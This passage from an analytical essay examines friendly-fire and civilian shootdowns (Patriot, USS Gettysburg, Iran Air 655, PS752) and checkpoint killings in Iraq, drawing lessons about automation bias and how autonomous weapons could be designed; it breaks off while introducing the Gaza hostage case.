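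Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, recalled in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database that operators' screens sometimes showed incoming ballistic missiles that didn't exist or were actually friendly aircraft. In one command post, he said, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" This is one journalist's recollection, but Army tests had also found that the software misclassified targets.

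### Why the crews trusted the software

The first of three shortfalls that the Defense Science Board identified behind the Patriot incidents was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". It had also done so in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently. With about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 sorties, a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually.

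The second shortfall was that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships shared information poorly. They lacked the links and software to routinely exchange and combine what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Commanders tended to assume that this exchange was routine.

The third was a mismatch between how crews operated the Patriot and the war they were fighting. The system ran largely on automatic, and crews had learned to trust its software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights to every enemy missile.

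Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false warnings in addition to those for the nine real missiles, so a crew that believed every warning would be wrong roughly 30% of the time. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same four errors would make up less than 0.5% of the warnings, and the crew would nearly always be right to believe them.

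American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory. With so few engagements, the data are compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 2% to 50%. The two errors amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, which is the danger to a pilot on any one flight.

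Hawley, a specialist in how people work with machines, blames the mistakes partly on automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and the crews' training didn't cover it. The Patriot community was also proud of its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley summarises its culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

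Over about 25 years, engineers had automated more and more of the Patriot, until its crews mainly supervised software. Designers left people to handle whatever the system couldn't, without working out what those tasks were or whether anyone could perform them. Training still consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. An Army inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Hawley therefore places much of the blame on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

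The crews' habits had some merit. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted interceptions at high altitude, which left crews little time to reconsider. More hesitant crews might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through. A working data link could have reduced both risks by giving crews more information without requiring them to be less willing to fire at missiles.

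Both the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team recommended giving operators more control. The board also wanted training that included confusing situations and surprises. These recommendations are sensible, but the operators who shot down the Tornado already had formal control over the launch. They lacked independent information, time, and practice in doubting the software. Hawley points out that a soldier who simply accepts the machine's recommendation isn't really supervising it. For the same reason, adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon would do little to protect a pilot whose transponder had failed.

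### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The Gettysburg had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had attacked the carrier's group with drones and missiles that night.

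The Navy published its investigation a year later. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy mainly blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and the failure of the cruiser's crew to challenge one another's mistakes. The detailed findings also describe a good deal of broken equipment.

The cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It displayed out-of-date information, didn't show Mode 5 replies and failed to match replies with tracks from the ship's other systems. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also unreliable. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having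 trouble too.

The sailors on duty didn't know that the IFF wasn't working. The Air Force Times reports that they also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Each belief made the other more dangerous, because if both had been true, an object heading for the carrier without an IFF reply would probably have been a missile. When IFF is broken, a friendly aircraft may not reply either, so the missing reply is almost no help in telling it from a missile.

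Several facts contradicted what the crew believed. The IFF had broken down repeatedly, and Link 16 had been out for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg's captain knew that commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt for incoming drones and missiles, and he had called his superiors to express concern. At about the time of the first launch, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

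The second launch came about a minute after the first. The investigation found that the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes, and that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), though TWZ quotes the phrase with "responsible" instead of "reasonable". They judged the decision by all the information available to him, including information he wasn't using. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation and that his team couldn't help him correct it. But they found that he could have understood and reduced two underlying problems, faulty equipment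 and the crew's lack of proficiency. They also found that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025.

The RAF board had been much more forgiving of the Patriot crew, and the difference is mostly fair. The Patriot crew's interrogator was working, and nobody could have told them about a fault inside the Tornado that its pilots hadn't noticed. The Gettysburg's faults were on board and had been recurring for weeks. Still, people far from the Red Sea had helped create the conditions in which the captain chose to fire. He had joined a carrier group whose other units he had operated with on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy later found that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and it has spent over $55 million correcting problems in their combat systems.

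By default, the crew treated an unknown object approaching during an attack as a missile. Unlike the Patriot's default, this one came largely from people's assumptions that night. An autonomous weapon could easily have the same default. If its software recorded only "no reply", and not whether its own IFF was working, it would make the sailors' mistake at every installation where the IFF was faulty.

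### Losses in the war with Iran

On the night of 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. CENTCOM said it was still investigating the cause.

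The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the F-15Es. TWZ (2026) thought this fitted the damage to one of the jets but couldn't confirm it, and Janes, a defence publisher, called the claim uncorroborated. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that a US official said the shootdown happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. These reports don't establish whether anyone sent the F-15Es an IFF query, whether the jets replied, or what rule the Kuwaitis were following.

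On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. The military's first public explanation, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026), was a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed American forces had fired on the jet. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether they hit it.

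The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches, so the Americans were once again looking for real threats among friendly aircraft. CENTCOM hasn't said what the attacking crew saw, how long they had to decide or whether automated classification played a part. The Pentagon has announced that it will use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for all such cases. The new term would cover a dead transponder, a mislabelled track and a pilot who ignored a correct reply, though each would need a different remedy.

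## Two airliners taken for attackers: Iran Air 655 and Flight PS752

The transponder on the Tornado that a Patriot battery destroyed in 2003 had probably failed, but Iran Air Flight 655's was working. It sent the correct civilian code from takeoff until two American missiles hit the plane on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The pilots had not answered a series of spoken radio warnings. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, the unit fired without getting an answer from its superiors.

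### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy was escorting tankers there. The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once and guides missiles to them. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. Vincennes and a frigate approached the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight.

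Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Its airway led toward the ships. The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes, and altitudes come from the ship's data.

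| Time | Distance | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft, and the crew labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | Vincennes sends the first warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | Vincennes sends the first warning on a civilian frequency; a sailor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
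| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; headquarters agrees but says to warn the aircraft first |
| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | The frigate USS Sides sends a warning; crew members on Vincennes begin to report a descent |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | Vincennes launches the first of two missiles |
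| 10:24:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The headquarters that agreed to the attack had no usable live data link, so it couldn't check the reports from Vincennes.

### How a civilian code became an F-14

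The crew treated Flight 655 as a probable enemy from the start because a standing instruction required ships to give that label to every aircraft coming from Iran. The sailor responsible for identification checked airline schedules when the aircraft appeared, but the flight had taken off 27 minutes after its scheduled 9:50 departure.

The airliner's transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. At about 10:20 the same sailor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with code 1100. The Navy associated that code with Iranian F-14s, some of which had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The crew was soon calling the aircraft an F-14 over the radio.

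Fogarty concluded that the reply probably came from a different aircraft. The marker on the sailor's console followed the selected aircraft automatically, but the "range gate", which set the area from which the console picked up transponder replies, had to be moved by hand. For almost 90 seconds the marker followed Flight 655 out to sea while the gate remained over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military plane on the ground there could have answered. The ship's main computers, which matched each reply to an aircraft, recorded only the code 6760 for Flight 655.

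A few people suspected that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer on Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought the aircraft was an Iranian airliner. They recalled telling the officer directing the ship's weapons, who didn't recall hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it wouldn't pass close to his ship.

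### A climb reported as a descent

Rogers heard the aircraft's correct altitude until it was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who relayed tracking data began announcing that it was descending and speeding up. The ship's data show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit, when it was flying at about 380 knots. Vincennes later reported that its target had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Fogarty traced one sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

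The inquiry never fully explained the mistake. The petty officer may have confused altitude with range, which really was decreasing, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts information to fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have seen the correct altitude on his console, but he trusted the spoken reports. Rogers's large screens couldn't display altitude.

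Senior commanders disagreed about how much the report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of CENTCOM, wrote that it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the crew would still have assumed the aircraft was hostile.

The timeline fits either view. Rogers had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark even though he believed it was an F-14 ignoring his warnings. By the time he fired, he had heard that it was descending, but it was also getting too close for his missiles to work well. If Crowe was right, accurate data would not have saved the passengers, because the crew would have fired on almost any aircraft from Bandar Abbas that kept approaching without answering.

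### Warnings the pilots may not have heard

President Ronald Reagan said the same day that the aircraft had "failed to heed repeated warnings" (Reagan Library, 1988). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, later counted 11 warnings. UPI (1988) reported that American ships sent seven on 243 megahertz, a military distress frequency that the airliner had no equipment to receive, and four on 121.5 megahertz, the civilian equivalent. The Navy counted five and four, respectively.

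In its briefing for ships entering the Gulf, the Navy advised that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so it had reason to expect silence on the military frequency. A missing reply there did not help distinguish a fighter from an airliner.

Vincennes sent three of the four civilian-frequency warnings, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*. The recordings show that the ship addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave details such as its course and speed. The pilots would have had to compare those numbers with their own instruments while climbing to recognise that the warnings were meant for them. Fogarty found that the Navy's standard wording didn't make clear which aircraft a ship was trying to reach.

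Only the warning from USS Sides was specific to Flight 655, and it came about 40 seconds before the airliner was destroyed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*. Even if the pilots heard it at once, they had very little time to work out what was happening, reply and turn.

Iran Air told its crews to monitor 121.5 megahertz at all times, but Fogarty thought the pilots of Flight 655 probably weren't, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. Crowe called their failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent". Even if Crowe was right, their silence was a poor reason to think they were attacking, because negligent airline pilots might also fail to respond.

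At about 10:24, as Rogers was firing, the pilots made a routine radio call to Bandar Abbas, reporting their position and that they were climbing through 12,000 feet. Vincennes could not hear such calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Each American ship in the Gulf had one radio for the civilian band, kept on 121.5 megahertz, and switching it to another frequency could take more than an hour.

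Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, less than a month earlier, the frigate USS Halyburton had challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered, turned as instructed and immediately had a near miss with another airliner.

### What could have cleared the airliner

The Navy's rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and attacking it, except when the aircraft showed hostile intent. A notice to pilots in the region had warned that ignoring requests for identification and flying in a threatening manner could put them at risk. An airliner that stayed on its airway, happened to be heading for a warship and didn't hear the radio could therefore fall under the exception.

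Further guidance advised ships to go beyond radio calls and use flares, signal lights or warning shots. They could act in self-defence if they were confident that the other party had received the warning and it kept approaching. Flares and lights would probably have done little at ten miles or more. But it was sensible to require confidence that the warning had been received, and the crew had no real basis for that confidence with Flight 655. Fogarty acknowledged that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away.

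Crowe discounted the signs that pointed to an airliner because an attacker could send a civilian code or fly along an airway to confuse its target. Even at 13,000 feet and nine miles away, an aircraft could dive and attack. Iranian military aircraft did sometimes use civilian codes and routes, but this reasoning left Flight 655 with few ways to show that it was harmless. It could answer, turn away or fly above 25,000 feet, where the Navy was unlikely to consider it a threat. Air traffic control had cleared it only to 14,000 feet.

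Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft of joining the gunboats' attack "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." This reverses the presumption of civilian status, under which the attacker needs evidence. ICAO's governing council blamed the shootdown on "errors in identification" in a 1989 resolution, which appears in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). That phrase describes the Mode II reply well but fits the "assumed enemy" label less well, because the crew applied the label exactly as instructed. Crist said he would have the instruction corrected.

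### A radar 107 degrees out

Iran's air defence forces were expecting an American attack on the morning Flight PS752 took off. The United States had killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, five days earlier, and Iran had just retaliated by firing missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. At about 4:00 Iran raised its alert level, which put the military in charge of authorising departures, according to World of Aviation. The military cleared PS752 at 6:10, and a missile unit fired at it within about five minutes of takeoff.

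Iran's civil aviation authority traced the disaster to the unit's radar, which nobody had realigned correctly after the unit's recent move. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west on a heading of 309 degrees, but the unit's equipment showed 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360). A plane leaving Tehran's airport therefore looked like something approaching the capital from the south-west. The Standard's *Iran agency says chain of errors caused Ukrainian plane crash* quotes the Iranian report as saying that the operator "lacked awareness" that the unit had moved. He therefore had no obvious reason to distrust the heading he saw.

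A misaligned radar gets an aircraft's bearing and heading wrong, but not its distance, speed or altitude. Those readings would still have been consistent with an airliner climbing after takeoff. DW reported that the Iranian authority itself said the operator could have recognised an airliner despite the bad data.

Under the procedure Iran described, the operator also needed a coordination centre to confirm the target before he could fire. A fault kept the unit's data from reaching the centre, according to Dawn's *Human errors led to Ukrainian airliner's downing, says Iran report*, and he fired without receiving a response. He launched a second missile 30 seconds later because the target was still on the same trajectory. Staying on course had also counted against Flight 655, though airliners normally do that.

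The Canadian government's Forensic Team called Iran's explanation incomplete in its *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. Military experts told the team that a command post directly above the unit would have been responsible for overseeing the operator and connected to the wider air defence network. Iran's final report presented the operator's actions as the primary cause. The team agreed that he had played a key role, but thought better planning could have prevented his actions. Iran had issued no notice warning airlines about the area around Tehran. The team pointed out that the two notices mentioned in Iran's report came out at 9:19 and 10:23, hours too late.

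So the evidence for the hold-fire rule comes from a government with an interest in blaming one man. Written procedure may have required permission to fire, while commanders led their units to expect a different rule when communications failed. American Patriot batteries in 2003, for example, were allowed to fire in self-defence when cut off from headquarters.

### What an automated rule would have changed

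The crew of the Vincennes took an aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. Near Tehran, if Iran's account is right, the operator was required to hold fire when he heard nothing from the coordination centre, but he fired anyway. Automation would have affected the two cases differently.

Software could have prevented two of the mistakes about Flight 655. The Aegis computers had the right code, speed and altitude, and their record of the flight contained neither the stray Mode II reply nor the imaginary descent. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. One of the ship's automated rules labeled some unknown aircraft as assumed enemies, but only those flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed.

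But programmers could also have automated the instructions the crew was following. Suppose the software assumed that every aircraft from Iran was hostile, sent warnings, and fired on anything that came within 20 miles without answering. Even with perfectly accurate data, it would have destroyed Flight 655 about a minute and a half sooner than Rogers did. It might also have counted all 11 warnings as unanswered, including the seven the airliner couldn't receive. Nobody would have had the chance to wait, as Rogers did at 20 miles, or to suggest that the aircraft was an airliner.

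A more cautious rule could have forbidden firing on any aircraft that was climbing along an airway and sending a civilian code. That would have saved Flight 655, but an Iranian pilot who learned of the rule could easily have copied the code and the route. The climb is a somewhat better test, because an attacker planning to drop bombs or crash into the ship must eventually stop climbing. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Waiting for a descent would still have been risky, since an aircraft ten miles away and closing at six miles a minute would reach the ship in about 100 seconds.

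A lock that prevented launch without an approval code from the coordination centre would probably have prevented the shootdown of PS752, despite the misaligned radar, the mistaken identification and the operator's decision to fire. But the same lock would have stopped the unit from firing at a real cruise missile while the communications link was down. An enemy could exploit this by jamming communications, which an Iranian general said had happened that night. Commanders who feared an American attack might have added an override for lost links, and the operator could then have used it to fire at PS752.

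A working link to the centre would have been a less reliable safeguard than the lock. The centre had cleared PS752 for departure, which the operator didn't know. But the unit would have reported a target in the wrong place and on the wrong heading. An officer comparing that report with the cleared flight might not have realised they were the same aircraft, and could have approved the launch in good faith.

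An autonomous weapon connected to the same radar would have had the same 107-degree error. If its target profile relied mainly on an object's position and heading, it could have attacked PS752 with no operator involved. But software could have checked the radar's alignment beforehand by comparing its picture with the known positions of scheduled flights. A radar that showed an airliner 107 degrees from its true bearing would have failed this check, and the software could have blocked the weapon from firing until someone corrected the alignment.

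## Drivers at Iraqi checkpoints and hostages in Gaza

In 1988, American sailors treated the silence of Flight 655's pilots as evidence of hostility, though the pilots may not have heard any warnings. US soldiers in Iraq after the 2003 invasion had to make similar judgements about approaching cars, with far less time. They used a procedure called escalation of force (EOF), a series of increasingly severe warnings that ends in lethal fire.

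The soldiers had good reason to fear cars. In March 2006 a gunner near Fallujah fired on a vehicle that was heading for a control point and turned out to be full of explosives. Lieutenant General Pete Chiarelli, then the second-ranking American general in Iraq, describes the incident in Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006). He thought many people would have died if the gunner had not reacted. He also wanted his troops to stop shooting so many harmless drivers, because he believed every such death created new insurgents.

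### From a hand signal to a bullet

American soldiers may shoot in self-defence at anyone who shows "hostile intent", which their standing rules define as "the threat of imminent use of force". Soldiers used escalation of force (EOF) to find out whether a driver had that intent. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists one version of the steps, known as the "5 Ss": shout, shock the driver with a bright light, show a weapon, take a split second to reconsider, and shoot. Practice varied between units. The table combines this list with the sequence that Graham Phillips, an army sergeant who served in Iraq, described to the clinic.

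| Stage | What the soldiers did | What the driver could make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and gestures | Put out warning signs, or waved | Nothing, if the driver couldn't see or read them |
| Sound | Shouted or used an air horn | Little, over a car radio; few young soldiers spoke Arabic |
| Light | Aimed a laser or spotlight at the road, then at the windscreen | That someone wanted attention, but not what they wanted |
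| Warning shot | Fired off to one side | Possibly nothing, or that someone was attacking |
| Disabling shot | Fired at the engine or tyres | That the car was under fire, but not who was firing or why |
| Lethal shot | Fired through the windscreen | Too late to respond |

A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in six seconds. If soldiers first signal at that distance, they have about one second for each stage, and the driver needs much of that second to react.

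Soldiers told the clinic about drivers who had failed to stop because they had faulty brakes, were using a phone, had left their glasses at home or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One officer said that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention". Louder and brighter warnings can eventually get an inattentive driver's attention, but a driver whose brakes have failed cannot stop and looks more hostile after each warning.

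An army lawyer told the clinic that when a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers infer that the driver saw the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose, and so probably means harm. Soldiers at a checkpoint could rarely confirm any of these inferences.

Soldiers could also treat turning back as suspicious, and a warning that doesn't make clear which response is safe is a poor test of intent. In one US military report, soldiers signalled with a laser and a spotlight to a car, which stopped abruptly and reversed away. They chased it, fired into the engine and then killed the driver. His two passengers told Channel 4 News' *Iraq war files* (2010) that there had been no signs or warning, and that they had turned because the soldiers rammed their car. *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) describes another case, in which soldiers pursued and shot a man who had made a "suspicious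 U-turn" near a checkpoint.

The early shots could also kill. In 2007 a gunner fired three warning shots and then four shots into a car's engine. The driver, a doctor who was reportedly taking a pregnant woman to hospital, died of his wounds. In another incident, a patrol's bullet ricocheted off concrete and killed a six-year-old 250 metres away.

### How many civilians died

The US military had no reliable count of these deaths for the first two years of the war. Its commanders began tracking escalation-of-force (EOF) incidents in July 2005. According to Macdonald (2006), a Reuters report from Baghdad, a military briefing put the toll for 2005 at seven Iraqi civilians a week, or about 350 that year. The figures for the first half of the year must come from less systematic records.

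Stars and Stripes reports better data for eight weeks in early 2006. The military logged more than 600 incidents, including many in which nobody fired a shot. Soldiers killed more than 30 Iraqi civilians and injured more than 60 in these incidents.

The longest series comes from the Iraq War Logs, about 400,000 US military reports that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Channel 4 News and its partners searched them for escalation-of-force (EOF) incidents at checkpoints and near patrols between 2004 and 2009. They found 834 people killed, 681 of them civilians, and 2,218 civilians wounded. *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths*, an Al Jazeera article reposted by Islamweb, puts the number of incidents in the logs at almost 14,000.

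The figure of 681 is probably too low, because the military's estimate for 2005 alone is more than half that number. The logs also depend on what soldiers noticed and wrote down. In January 2005 a patrol in Tal Afar killed Hussein and Camille Hassan, who were driving with six children in the back seat. The log records the children as unharmed, but a bullet had paralysed 11-year-old Rakan Hassan.

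Observers sometimes reported more deaths than the military did. After soldiers fired on a van near Najaf in March 2003, US Central Command said the soldiers had killed seven women and children. A Washington Post reporter at the checkpoint reported 10 deaths, according to PBS's *Civillian Casualties Result From Incidents At Checkpoints* (2003).

Rights groups investigated individual deaths instead of compiling national totals. A 2003 Human Rights Watch study, excerpted in the ICRC's *Iraq, Use of Force by United States Forces in Occupied Iraq*, covers civilians whom US forces killed in Baghdad after 1 May that year, at checkpoints and elsewhere. It concluded that the military wasn't deliberately targeting civilians but was doing too little to avoid harming them. Such research can recover details that a military log may omit. Human Rights Watch describes a Baghdad driver who sped toward a checkpoint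 during a local power cut with loud music playing, apparently unaware of the checkpoint. Soldiers shouted and fired warning shots, a witness said, and then killed him.

A senior military intelligence source told Reuters that there were about 4,000 escalation-of-force (EOF) incidents in 2005, and that fewer than 2% of them later proved to involve real danger to the troops. Reuters couldn't confirm this.

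Among the dead in the War Logs, 153 of 834 (18%) were not civilians. That share is much higher than 2%, which suggests that the warnings turned away many harmless drivers before anyone fired at them. But the two figures come from different records, and soldiers may have mislabelled some of the people they killed. Even at 18%, about four in five of the dead were civilians.

The logs list only 13 coalition troops killed in similar incidents. More might have died if gunners had waited longer, so the figure can't show how much risk waiting would have added.

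The officers who investigated these killings found that most broke no rule. Gregory reviewed 154 declassified reports on escalation-of-force incidents. Investigators found that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 cases and violated them in five. In one case, soldiers killed a man who was wandering in the road because they mistook the potato in his hand for a grenade.

Critics blame the rules for leaving too much to a soldier's perception, and the Harvard clinic wants the military to narrow its definition of an "imminent" threat. Gregory thinks narrower rules would help only partly, because soldiers often act on instinct, and that instinct leads them to see some people, especially young men, as dangerous before those people do anything. An autonomous weapon's designers could build the same assumption into a target profile, even though the weapon would not feel fear.

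### Whether anyone warned Nicola Calipari

On the night of 4 March 2005, the Italian intelligence agent Nicola Calipari was riding to Baghdad airport, escorting Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers he had just arranged. American soldiers stationed to keep traffic off the airport road fired on the car, killing Calipari and wounding Sgrena.

Italy and the United States investigated the killing together but could not agree, and each published its own report. Williams and Tyson (2005) compare the two reports in *Italy Disputes U.S. Report on Agent's Death*. The Americans concluded that the car was speeding and failed to respond to signals to stop, and that the soldiers had acted properly. The Italians rejected those conclusions. They accepted the killing was unintentional, but thought that tension, inexperience and stress had probably led some soldiers to "react instinctively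 and with little control".

Both reports agree that there were no warning signs. According to Human Rights Watch (2005), the American inquiry found that the company had not put out rubber speed bumps or signs telling drivers to slow down, and that nobody had trained the unit to run this kind of checkpoint. A senior officer in the same army had told Human Rights Watch in 2003 that signs and barriers were among the lessons of the invasion. Dawn reports that the American inquiry also acknowledged that the soldiers had no written rules for a blocking operation.

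The dispute is therefore whether the soldiers gave the car any other signal in time for its driver to respond. The Italians objected that only the soldiers' testimony supported the claim that the car was speeding. They also called its speed "irrelevant", according to The Washington Times (2005). If nobody had told the driver to slow down, driving fast on an airport road at night was weak evidence of an attack.

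Physical evidence might have settled some of this, but much of it was gone. The soldiers' two armoured vehicles had left to take Sgrena to hospital, and US forces quickly removed the car. Investigators could no longer measure distances or work out the car's speed and the bullets' paths. The Italians added that the Americans hadn't counted the bullets and that the unit's duty log had disappeared.

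The soldiers may have given a signal that the people in the car had no time to recognise. If gunfire followed a flash of light almost at once, the driver could think it was an ambush even though the soldier meant the light as a warning. An automated sentry could at least record when it issued each challenge, though not whether anyone understood it.

The American inquiry recommended no discipline. In DVIDS's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005), the military announced that Calipari's death was not due to negligence by the soldiers. That may be fair, given how little training and equipment they had for the task, but it leaves open whether the officers who sent an untrained unit without signs were negligent.

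### Lasers, traffic cones and counting heads

Chiarelli took up his post in January 2006 and tried to tighten the procedure without changing the rules of engagement. His command tested lasers that could attract a driver's attention without a shot. It made videos explaining to soldiers that an erratic driver might be a distracted mother with a car full of children. It also worked with Iraq's interior ministry on a media campaign to teach drivers what to do. One brigade commander asked for cones, signs, sawhorses and spike mats to block the road well ahead of a convoy. In April Chiarelli ordered senior commanders to investigate every escalation-of-force incident that caused serious casualties.

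He also wanted gunners to count the people in each car, because suicide car bombers nearly always drove alone. The Hassans' car held eight people, so this rule might have saved the parents if the patrol could have seen inside. Bombers who learned of the rule could have brought passengers, but recruiting people to die is much harder than learning to obey a hand signal.

By the military's count, soldiers were killing seven civilians a week in 2005, four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. The number of incidents fell by much less, from around 70 a week early in 2006 to about 50 in one week of June. Soldiers were still challenging many cars but killing fewer of the people in them, which is what better warnings should achieve.

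It is unclear how much of this was due to Chiarelli. Much of the fall from seven to four came before his measures could have had much effect, and closer scrutiny may have made some soldiers less willing to report a death. In the following year, US soldiers still killed or wounded 429 Iraqi civilians at checkpoints or near convoys, according to McClatchy figures in Democracy Now!'s *429 Iraqis Killed, Wounded at U.S. Checkpoints in Past Year* (2007). That is about eight a week, compared with at least 11 a week in early 2006.

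The Harvard clinic reports that the United Nations counted 205 civilian deaths in escalation-of-force (EOF) incidents in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013, including those that Afghan forces caused. The annual toll was between 36 and 45 through 2011. It fell to 14 in 2012, when international forces introduced new EOF procedures, then rose to 31 in 2013. Afghan forces caused most of the deaths that year, and the clinic suspects that nobody had passed the new procedures on to them.

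Unlike the warnings, a barrier such as a spike mat can stop a car whose driver is deaf, distracted or unable to brake. Barriers also give soldiers more time to decide whether to shoot. But a convoy on a crowded road can't put barriers around every car it passes.

### Three hostages in Shejaiya

Most of the Iraqi drivers did not give the signal soldiers were waiting for. Three Israeli hostages in Gaza gave several signals over five days, but Israeli soldiers suspected a trap.

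Hamas had seized Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz during its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In December Israeli troops were fighting in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City where the three were captive. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) later reconstructed what happened in the IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023):

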